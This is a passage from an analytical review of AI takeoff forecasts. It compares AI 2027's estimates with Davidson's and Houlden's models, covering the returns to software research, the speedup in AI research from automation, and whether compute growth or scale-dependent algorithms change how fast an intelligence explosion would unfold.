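After comparing this with the survey results, they chose a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. They went lower partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. They think this AI is probably closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its SAR, and their 8 is somewhat higher than the coder's 5. The comparison is rough because they measure the speedup against progress in 2020–2024, while AI 2027 measures it against what people could do at the time without AI. Still, Davidson's newer estimate gives little reason to think that AI 2027's first multiplier is too high.

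AI might also avoid the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can draw reliable conclusions from models a thousandth of the full size can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. They treat this ability as fixed, which would be wrong if AI were better at it than people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but small experiments may reveal little about which new methods work at the largest scale.

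Some work takes a long time however many researchers a company has. A large training run can last three months or more. AI might shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far this can go.

### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

By late 2026, AI could complete many research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents are speeding up AI research and where they still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

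METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, found in November 2026 that the abilities AI needs for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues summarise AI companies' own tests, in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem but solved few of the complex debugging problems.

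A high success rate doesn't measure how much agents speed up research. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, must check the results, and may spend most of their time on other things. OpenAI has also reported 3.1 days of agent work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents and doesn't mean they could replace three times its staff.

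A figure from Anthropic is closer to what Davidson means by automation. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that work also made up 26% of the total value, Davidson's formula would give a speedup of 1.4 to 2.5 times. But AI may have done the less valuable work, and the figure leaves out the help AI gave people with the rest.

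Workers' own estimates are in a similar range. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about 4 times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Anthropic's engineers were also adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress.

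Even accurate productivity figures would overstate the speedup in AI progress, because research depends on more than people. In Davidson and Houlden's model, making every researcher four times as productive doubles the rate of software progress. Researchers would have to become 25 times as productive to reach AI 2027's fivefold speedup.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculated that, even if the factor of 4 were right, AI would have raised research productivity by about 9% for each point that models gained on Epoch AI's capability index since early 2025. In their rough model, the gain would have to be about 15% per point for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. They expect the gain per point to increase as AI improves, so the average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the newest models.

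AI has also started to show some research taste. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from about half for the company's 2025 models. This is direct evidence about the skill that AI 2027's largest multipliers depend on, although a win rate doesn't measure how much progress the better decisions would bring.

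## Whether software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips

A progress multiplier of 25 may not keep progress fast for long, because the human pace it multiplies falls as the easy improvements run out. But better software also gives a company more or better AI researchers, and if this effect is strong enough, progress speeds up even if the company never buys another chip.

### The condition for acceleration

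If AI does all of a company's research, doubling the efficiency of its software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then improve the software further. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last if this workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and takes longer than the last if it grows more slowly. Davidson called the accelerating case a "software-only singularity" in 2023 and now calls it a software intelligence explosion.

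Whether software progress accelerates depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose 1,000 AIs take a year to double that total. Doubling it again takes twice as much work. If *r* is 1, the software has also doubled, so the company can run 2,000 AIs on the same chips and the second doubling takes another year. If *r* is 2, the software has doubled twice, so 4,000 AIs can do the work in half a year.

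The time between doublings of the software itself follows from the same reasoning. Each one takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AIs are doing it, so

> next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doubling times shrink. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold and notes that it applies only if the stock of compute stays constant. If the stock grows, research effort can rise faster than software efficiency.

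The formula assumes that twice as many AIs get twice as much done. Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought allows for duplicated effort and limited experiment compute. Their median guess is that doubling the number of AIs multiplies the pace of progress by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23. This multiplies the formula's exponent by 0.3, which leaves the threshold at 1 but makes progress speed up or slow down much more gradually.

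| r | Length of each software doubling compared with the last, simple formula | With Davidson and Houlden's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 86% |
| 2 | 71% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 89% | 97% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 200% | 123% |

If *r* stayed above 1 forever, the doubling times would add up to a finite total. For example, with an *r* of 2 and a first doubling that takes a month, the simple formula gives infinitely many doublings in about three and a half months. But *r* would fall as software approached the limits of what a given amount of compute can do.

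Whether *r* is above 1 also matters less than the word "singularity" suggests. With an *r* of 1.2 and Davidson and Houlden's adjustment, software efficiency has to double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubles. A company whose *r* is below 1 can still make a great deal of progress even as its progress slows. In one of Davidson's examples, successive doublings take 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, so the software becomes 16 times as efficient in 30 weeks.

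### What Davidson assumed in 2023

In the 2023 study, Davidson assumed that the efficiency of software for training AGI was doubling every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, since most measurements in particular areas of AI showed a doubling every one to two years. Assuming a shorter doubling time would have moved his AGI forecast two to five years earlier and made the predicted takeoff faster.

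Davidson estimated *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. OpenAI had found that efficiency at an image-recognition task was growing by 52% a year. A count of people publishing on computer vision, adjusted for salaries, suggested that research effort was growing by about 20% a year. The ratio is roughly 2.5. Davidson then halved it to 1.25 because he expected slower progress on AGI than on image recognition. In the simulation, each doubling of cumulative research spending therefore doubles software efficiency 1.25 times.

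The estimate of research effort is the less reliable part of this calculation. The same method gave growth of 36% a year for research on language and 42% for research on graphs (data about networks). With 42% instead of 20%, *r* would have been about 1.2 before Davidson halved it. He thought all three growth rates were probably too high, which would make *r* higher. In the simulation, he let *r* vary from 0.8 to 5.

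An *r* of 1.25 is only just above the threshold, and Davidson considered separately how likely a software-only singularity was. The *Takeoff speeds report* shows how his probability changed as he took more into account:

| Consideration | Probability of a software-only singularity |
|---|---|
| Improvements in efficiency alone, based on image recognition | About 50% |
| AI also becomes more capable | About 85% |
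| The supply of compute for experiments is fixed | About 70% |
| Some past progress depended on moving to larger hardware | About 65% |

If a singularity did happen, he expected it to improve software by two to three orders of magnitude, or 100 to 1,000 times, before it ended. Without the last two considerations, he would have guessed about five orders of magnitude.

The evidence for the 65% is thin. After adjustments, data on image recognition suggested an *r* of about 1, and a broad survey of computer algorithms suggested about 1.2. A very rough estimate based on a 2013 study by Katja Grace was about 2, the only one comfortably above the threshold.

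### How fast software has been improving

More recent measurements show much faster progress than Davidson assumed.

| Source of the estimate | Time for efficiency to double | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 assumption for AGI | 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| OpenAI, image recognition | 16 months | 0.23 |
| Epoch AI, image recognition | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Epoch AI, training of language models | 8 to 9 months | 0.40 to 0.45 |
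| Ho and colleagues, many models on a common scale | 4.6 months | 0.78 |

The last row is the sixfold annual improvement from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025). At that rate, software improves as much in one year as Davidson expected in six and a half years.

Software may have improved quickly because companies did much more research, so fast progress alone doesn't show that *r* is high. A sixfold improvement is about 2.6 doublings, so *r* is about 2.6 if cumulative research effort doubles each year, 1.3 if it grows fourfold, and 1 if it grows sixfold. Combining the sixfold figure with Davidson's 20% growth in research effort would give an *r* of about 9, which is hard to believe. Research effort has probably grown much faster than 20%, and some of the improvement must have come from running more experiments on more chips.

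*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares evidence from several fields and concludes that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put *r* above 1. It also stresses that software progress is very hard to measure.

### Where AI 2027's r of 4 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would need for a particular step and calculated the *r* this implies, rather than estimating *r* from data on past progress.

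The step runs from an AI as good as the company's median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is as good as the best. AI 2027 estimates that the company will have done about ten years' worth of research, at its 2025 pace, by the time it builds the median-level AI, and guesses that people would need another five years to build the SAR. Going from 10 years to 15 is about 0.6 doublings of cumulative effort. Based on a survey of researchers, AI 2027 takes the SAR's work to be worth about five times as much as the median researcher's, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an *r* of about 4.

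The result depends heavily on the five-year figure. If people needed ten years, cumulative effort would double exactly once and *r* would be 2.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work through this case. Their 80% interval for the step runs from 1 to 25 years, and at 25 years *r* would be about 1.3.

AI 2027 compares its estimate of 4 with two of Davidson's, 2 from 2022 and 1.2 from work he was about to publish. The 2023 simulation uses a different value, 1.25. The 2 comes from Davidson's discussion of the software-only singularity, where he lowered his estimate from 3 because the supply of compute for experiments would be fixed. The 1.2 is the median in his paper with Houlden, which they reached after a series of adjustments.

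| What Davidson and Houlden take into account | r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training AI to recognise images | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and other improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer move on to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Further improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

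Their estimate reaches 4 halfway down the list, and the last three adjustments then cut it by 70%. Two of those three apply because the company has no new chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume no new chips, but they account for this only in their guess about how long people would need.

The estimates also use different units. In the 2023 simulation, software doubles when training needs half as much compute. For Davidson and Houlden, it doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, it doubles when the AI's research is worth twice as much. This is a bigger step than doubling the number of copies, which speeds up progress by only about 23% under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions. Their equations make a matching discount when they add up research effort, so the threshold is 1 in both cases. But one estimate comes from trends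 in image recognition and the other from a guess about five years of future work, so 1.2 and 4 aren't two measurements of the same thing.

The forecasters Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a still lower *r*. They think it is probably near or below 1 because research depends on experiments and data. If it does start above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 before software has improved tenfold. In response, Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that these factors matter but expect *r* to stay well above 1. They also say an *r* of 2 is within their range of uncertainty.

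### What a lower r would do to the AI 2027 forecast

Since Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their formula, it's possible to see how much their forecast depends on *r*. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the SAR as the SAR is above the median researcher, so getting there takes twice as many doublings of cumulative effort. If *S* is the number of years of research the company has done by the time it builds the SAR, then

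> human-only time from SAR to SIAR = S × (S/10)² − S

With an *S* of 15, this comes to about 19 years. A lower *r* makes *S* larger, because the company needs more research to build the SAR. For a fivefold improvement, *S* is 10 × 5^(1/*r*). The calculation below uses Davidson's values of *r* in this formula and keeps AI 2027's multipliers of 25 and 250.

| r | Years of research by the SAR (S) | Human-only time from SAR to SIAR | Calendar time with AI |
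|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | 22 | 89 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.2 | 38 | 520 years | 8 years |

Lowering *r* from 4 to 2 adds about 13 months to this one step, which is as long as the median for the entire takeoff in AI 2027. It would also lengthen the other steps, because people would need about 12 years instead of 5 to get from the median researcher to the SAR. If the superhuman coder still arrived after the first year of that human work, the step from there to the SAR would take about 1.1 calendar years instead of 0.4. The same formula gives nearly two years for the step from the SIAR to superintelligence. The whole takeoff would then last about four and a half years.

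Davidson's model with Houlden also has a median *r* of 1.2, but it usually produces much faster progress than the eight years in the bottom row would suggest. Most of the difference comes from the other number in AI 2027's formula, the ten years of research the company has already done.

Davidson and Houlden infer this number from the recent pace of progress, assuming that software, in their units, has been doubling every three months. Their median inputs then imply that all past research adds up to only about 1.4 years of work at the current pace. The total can be that small because the field has grown so quickly that most of its work is recent, and a smaller total takes less time to double. If 1.4 replaces 10 in the formula and *r* stays at 1.2, the human-only time falls from 520 years to about 75, and the calendar time from 8 years to about 1.2.

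So the choice of *r* could account for much of the difference between a fast and a slow forecast, but only if the rest of the calculation stays the same. Someone who accepts a lower *r* because of Davidson's evidence should probably also reconsider the ten years, which would cancel out much of the delay.

### Measuring progress "down" and "up"

Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute their higher *r* mainly to a disagreement about how to count new capabilities. One way to measure how much AI algorithms improved between 2015 and 2025 is to take what AI could do in 2015 and see how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match it. They call this measuring "down". Measuring "up" means taking what AI can do in 2025 and asking how much more compute a 2015 algorithm would need to match it.

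The two methods can give very different answers. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021. Stockfish can match Fritz with 100 to 500 times less computation, so chess software improved by two to three OOMs measured down. Fritz gains so little from extra computation that it would need over ten billion times as much to match Stockfish, so the improvement measured up is more than ten OOMs.

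Most data on software progress, including the image-recognition studies behind Davidson's estimates, track how much less compute an algorithm needs over time to reach a fixed score. This is because, as Eth and Davidson point out, that quantity is fairly easy to measure, while a new ability is much harder to quantify. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting its GPT-3.5 model for conversation and adding a simple interface. It was clearly an improvement, but nobody can say how many doublings it was equivalent to.

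Davidson corrects for this by doubling *r*. In the paper with Houlden, the correction factor is the number of doublings of AI copies that would be as useful to a company as using a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a more capable AI. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is far too little. They argue that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would never play as well as the best computer programs, even if he studied for billions of years. Old training methods might likewise be unable to reach some new abilities with any amount of compute or data. The improvement would then be infinite if measured by how much more compute or data the old methods would need to match those abilities.

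Davidson's own study gives AI 2027 some support. Among its open questions, it notes that the first algorithm to achieve something new often uses orders of magnitude less compute than any earlier algorithm would have needed. This doesn't fit a model in which the compute required for every task falls gradually each year. If such jumps are common, it may even be wrong to assume, as the compute-centric model does, that 2020 algorithms could have produced AGI with enough compute.

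But a large improvement measured up doesn't necessarily mean a large *r*. The feedback loop depends on how much better the AI becomes at research, not on how much compute an obsolete algorithm would have needed to match the new one. That amount can be enormous just because the old algorithm had stopped improving with more compute. In the chess comparison, Stockfish's lead was about 1,000 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, when both programs did relatively little computation. With 100 times as much, the lead was about 800 points, which is huge but far from infinite.

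The Carlsen example also leaves out how much research it took to invent the better method. The ratio *r* depends on that as well as on how much better the method is, so *r* could still be low if new abilities are very valuable but take decades of work to discover.

There is also a risk of counting the same progress twice. Eth and Davidson explain that a company can usually turn more efficient training into a more capable AI by training a larger model. Some of the progress measured as greater capability is therefore the same progress that researchers have already measured as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Davidson tries to convert one measure into the other with a factor of 2. Justifying a much larger factor would require evidence that new abilities are worth far more to research than the human productivity studies suggest.

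Kokotajlo and Lifland make a good case that efficiency data alone would put *r* too low. But they don't show by how much, and they didn't get their value of 4 by measuring progress in any field.

### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over all of a company's AI research, with compute held constant. They measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the 2020–2024 rate. They assumed half of that progress came from software and half from compute, so three years of overall progress in their simulation requires six years' worth of software improvements.

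| Amount of AI progress | Probability that it happens within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

GPT-2, ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came out three years apart. Three years of progress increases effective compute about 1,000-fold, and six years increases it about a million-fold. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase could take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million, each thinking four times faster. The gap in ability between these AIs and the top human expert would also be about three times the gap between the top and median experts. AI 2027 defines the SIAR as exceeding the top expert by only twice the gap between the top and median experts, so on this estimate a company might build one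 with fewer than six years of progress.

The paper also compares its results with AI 2027. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate about a 20% chance that the software intelligence explosion is faster than in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario. They therefore consider a one-year takeoff entirely possible, but near the fast end of what they expect.

Their assumptions about *r* are one reason. They assume it is between 0.4 and 3.6, so AI 2027's value of 4 is just above their range. Only about a quarter of their simulations start with an *r* above 2. In about 40%, *r* starts below 1 and progress slows from the beginning, although the initial speedup may still be large enough to fit several years of progress into one.

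Even if *r* starts above 1, it falls as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs before reaching those limits, and they lower *r* steadily to zero over that range. If *r* starts at 1.2 and 11 OOMs remain, it falls below 1 after slightly less than two OOMs.

The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight. The model assumes that more effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past, and that no new kind of AI replaces the current one. It also starts at full automation, by which time weaker AI may already have found many of the easier improvements. The paper also tests a version in which AI's help builds up over five years. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changes, but the chance of fitting in ten rises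 to about 30%. This version begins earlier, when *r* is higher and software is further from its limits.

### Whether the cycles can keep getting shorter

In August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that runaway growth requires the time per improvement cycle to shrink towards zero. An endless series of doublings fits into a finite period only if each doubling is shorter than the last, with no minimum length. If every new generation of AI takes at least a month to build and test, then however clever the researchers are, there can be at most 12 generations in a year.

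The most obvious limit on how quickly a company can produce new AI generations is the length of a training run. If a company has to train each new AI from scratch for three months, it can't complete more than four generations a year. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this but think companies could work around it, because better algorithms can also shorten training runs. A company could use part of each improvement to finish training sooner and the rest to make the AI more capable.

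Davidson and Houlden tested this idea in another version of their simulation. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. In a typical software intelligence explosion, the pace therefore doubles after about six doublings of software efficiency instead of five. The probabilities barely change. But this version still allows training to become shorter without limit, so it doesn't answer Ord's objection if part of the cycle has a fixed length.

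Ord's condition applies to runaway growth, which AI 2027's forecast doesn't depend on. If each cycle took a month and doubled software efficiency, software would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year without progress ever accelerating. A minimum cycle time is a bigger problem for AI 2027's last step, from the SIAR to superintelligence. The median length of that step is only about two months, which leaves little time for even one training run of the usual length.

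## Growth in computing power during takeoff

Companies would keep buying chips during a takeoff. Davidson's 2023 model includes these purchases, and they produce most of its early progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave them out. This makes their takeoff slower, so it can't explain why they forecast a faster one than Davidson does.

### Where the 2023 model gets more compute

The largest training run can grow because the world spends more on AI chips, because one company uses a larger share of them, or because each dollar buys more computation. Davidson makes a separate guess about each, starting from wake-up, the point when investment takes off.

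In the 2023 compute-centric model, Tom Davidson expects world spending on AI chips to double about every three years. Chip factories take a long time to build, so he looked at how fast semiconductor revenue had been growing and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime, when that industry also faced a sudden surge in demand.

The share of chips in the largest run can rise faster, because a company only has to redirect chips that already exist. Davidson guesses that this share triples every year, though he also gives the growth rate as 72%, which compounds to only about a doubling. Within a few years the share reaches a cap of about a tenth of the world's AI compute. From then on, spending on the largest run grows only as fast as overall spending on AI chips. Davidson also limits spending on the largest run to about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion, but AGI usually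 arrives in the simulation before any run costs that much.

Hardware research is the slowest to respond, even though its returns are high. In the historical data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, compared with Davidson's estimate of 1.25 for software. But cumulative spending is hard to double. It was growing by about 5% a year, so the total was about 20 times the annual budget. Even if the industry doubled its budget, the total would grow by only about 10% over the next year.

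Davidson expects the annual research budget to grow by about 17% a year after wake-up, based partly on how fast US defence and space research grew after the Second World War. Growth in cumulative spending then takes about eight years to pass 10% a year. At first, FLOP per dollar still doubles only about every three years, though it would eventually double every ten months. He finds this "a little slow", since companies might more than double their research budgets at once, but he doubts that the industry could use so much new money well.

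Davidson's assumptions about spending and FLOP per dollar imply that the world's annual purchases of AI compute initially grow by about 60% a year. Actual growth has been much faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies installed 2.7 times as much AI compute in 2025 as in 2024, which tripled the world's total stock. Chips have also improved faster than Davidson assumed. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.

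### How automation speeds up the supply of chips

In the simulation, AI adds to the cumulative total of hardware research, and the high return on that research makes computation much cheaper. Faster economic growth also provides money for more chips and for the equipment that hardware research needs.

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles every | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
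| 10 years | 3.1 years | 21 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

These figures are medians from the 10,000 runs. Hardware progress barely speeds up until the last few years, but by the final year hardware improves almost as fast as software, which by then doubles every ten weeks. Davidson thinks world output grows too fast in the simulation, because it ignores delays in deploying AI.

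The 2023 model includes a delay between hardware research and the resulting chips, since manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade their factories or build new ones. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays for different kinds of improvement. Training a new AI system takes about three months, and smaller software improvements take much less. A factory can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but a company needs a lot of the new chips before they make much difference. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, which suggests that the industry would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. New factories take years to build, and the largest data centres take about two years each, according to Epoch AI.

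### Why AI 2027 holds compute fixed

Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train better AI, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. They therefore keep the compute for both training and experiments at the level the company had when it trained the superhuman coder (SC). Their definition of the progress multiplier allows the company to add only about 1% to its compute. They say they would have liked to model compute growth but didn't have time.

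This simplification is reasonable for a takeoff that lasts a year, but much worse for one that lasts decades. Any large data centre that opens during a one-year takeoff was already under construction when the takeoff began, so AI can't do much to increase the supply of computing power before it ends.

The fixed stock of compute is still very large. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, counts compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 was Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Kokotajlo and Lifland use Dean's forecast to estimate that the leading company will have about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If it uses 5% of them to run AI researchers, it can run 200,000 copies, each producing about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. They consider this workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best researchers working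 at 30 times normal speed.

Dean expects the company to have plenty of researchers by then but too little compute for their experiments, so running even more copies wouldn't help much. In the projection, the share of compute used to run copies stays at 6%, while the share for experiments more than doubles.

| Use of the leading company's compute | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 7 million | 15 million |
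| Experiments | 14% | 35% |
| Training runs | 30% | 20% |
| Producing training data | 27% | 22% |
| Serving customers | 20% | 13% |
| Running AI researchers | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring AI | 3% | 4% |

These figures belong to the *AI 2027* story, in which the company's compute doubles during the takeoff. The compute for its experiments grows from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year to more than 5 million at the end, because the company adds new chips and moves existing ones from other uses. The takeoff forecast includes neither change. It also isn't entirely consistent about the starting point, since a company that stopped adding chips in March 2027 would have closer to 7 million H100-equivalents than to the 10 million Kokotajlo and Lifland use to count its AI researchers.

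Even in the story, most of the progress comes from software. The company has put about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP into training its best model by March 2027. Adding another 2 × 10²⁸ by December doubles the total, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). AI-designed chips contribute little, since Dean expects them to raise the efficiency of the average new chip in 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. In the 2023 model, AI has several years to work on chips before full automation, so it improves them much more.

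Dean's projections have held up fairly well so far. In them, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, from an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

### What compute growth would do to the median

Growth in computing power can only speed up AI progress, so adding it to AI 2027's forecast would make the takeoff faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland think some hardware growth makes a takeoff of less than a year even more likely.

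Accounting for compute growth would probably change the median by only a couple of months. If the company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projects, it can run more experiments, which speeds up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that cutting compute tenfold slows research to 40% of its previous pace. If the same relationship holds when compute increases, doubling compute makes research about a third faster. Larger training runs also improve AI directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland credit compute with about half of current progress, so a year of compute growth adds roughly as much progress as a year of human software research.

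Adding both effects to the formula shortens the calculated takeoff from 10.3 months to about 8. The direct effect accounts for only two or three weeks of this reduction, because one extra year of progress is very little compared with the 118 years of human work the takeoff requires. The two-month reduction may still be an overestimate, because the researchers who answered the Twitter poll mostly expected ten times the compute to make them no more than twice as fast, while the reversed rule implies 2.5 times as fast.

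The 2023 model depends far more on compute. In the toy model without AI help, software initially contributes 0.13 of the 0.7 OOMs that effective compute gains each year. If chips and spending stopped growing, software alone would take about 30 years to cross the four-OOM gap, compared with eight years when all three grow. AI help would shorten both times, but the 2023 model would still forecast a much slower takeoff with a fixed stock of chips.

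The forecasts disagree about software by more than is apparent from their headline numbers, because growing compute speeds up takeoff only in Davidson's. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is short because they assume that better software is enough to reach superintelligence and that AI will improve software extremely quickly.

### What it would do to the slow cases

Compute growth matters much more when software progress stalls. In at least a tenth of AI 2027's runs, superintelligence arrives after 2100, but that result depends on the unrealistic assumption that the company never gets another chip. Dean thinks growth in chip production will slow after 2027, when AI chips start to use up the capacity of the most advanced factories. Even so, the slower growth and steady improvements in chip design would together increase the world's compute tenfold every four or five years.

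More chips might also restart the feedback loop. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, Davidson and colleagues give a 50% chance that progress accelerates when AI improves only its own software. The chance rises to 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if AI and robots build the chip factories too. They also estimate that better chips could eventually add about six OOMs of effective compute, and that building more chips could add another five without capturing energy in space.

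AI 2027's long tail therefore shows what happens if software stalls and nothing else changes. A forecast that let compute grow would probably have far fewer runs that last until 2100, and more that take years or decades. Holding compute fixed may also partly explain why AI 2027 has a faster median but a longer tail than the 2023 model, in which growing compute keeps advancing AI even when research goes badly.

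### Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

A more serious problem for AI 2027 is that software might improve more slowly once compute stops growing. Researchers discovered nearly all the algorithms of the past decade while training runs were getting larger every year. If those algorithms worked so well because of the extra compute, past software progress is a poor guide to how much progress a company could make with a fixed number of chips.

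Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to this objection together with several others about compute. Most of their reply concerns the value of good researchers. They cite their survey, the very high salaries AI companies pay their best people, and the advantages AIs have in working together. They also argue that AI will still be far from the limits of intelligence when it takes over research. Only their point that AI models keep getting better at a fixed cost deals directly with scale. But they concede that some of this improvement comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and training the larger model also costs money.

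*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the objection. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its algorithmic improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

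They then compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at the lowest level of performance they compared to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the advantage was about 350-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data together account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured in OOMs.

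This means an algorithm can seem to keep improving after researchers have stopped working on it. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a Transformer with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. As training runs grow, its efficiency compared with an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, and they name AI 2027 among the forecasts that need correcting. These limits could also make good ideas harder to find, because an algorithm that will be excellent at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment.

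The study extrapolates far beyond its largest models, which had only about 29 million parameters, and its result is sensitive to exactly how LSTMs improve with size. It also stops in 2023, before companies made most of their progress with reinforcement learning and reasoning models. A company whose compute stops growing in 2027 still has a huge amount of it, so it can use every algorithm that works well at that scale. It loses only the gains that would have come from scaling up further.

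Davidson had already allowed for some of this when he and Houlden lowered their estimate of *r*. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he concluded that they do, but probably not by much. The size of the effect depends on how people measure progress. A comparison between 2012 and 2023 includes eleven years of compute growth, but he guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, when compute has hardly changed.

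In one of Davidson's made-up examples, mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If the advantage grows steadily between the two and training runs grow fivefold a year, three months of growth adds only about 5% to the measured gain. This is a good answer if companies do measure progress that way, but Davidson is guessing that they do, and he asks them to publish the data. The objection still applies to estimates of *r* that rely on public data covering many years.

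Historical trends can't easily settle the matter, because compute and AI capabilities have grown together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete about half the time. The time horizon and compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so the time horizon grows in proportion to compute and a software-only singularity is impossible. But the model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, so it isn't evidence for that dependence.

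Anthropic's experience in 2026 is some evidence that AI software can improve without ever larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world. Dean had expected the leading company to be using 40 times as much by early 2026. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can keep its training runs small while using more and more chips for experiments.

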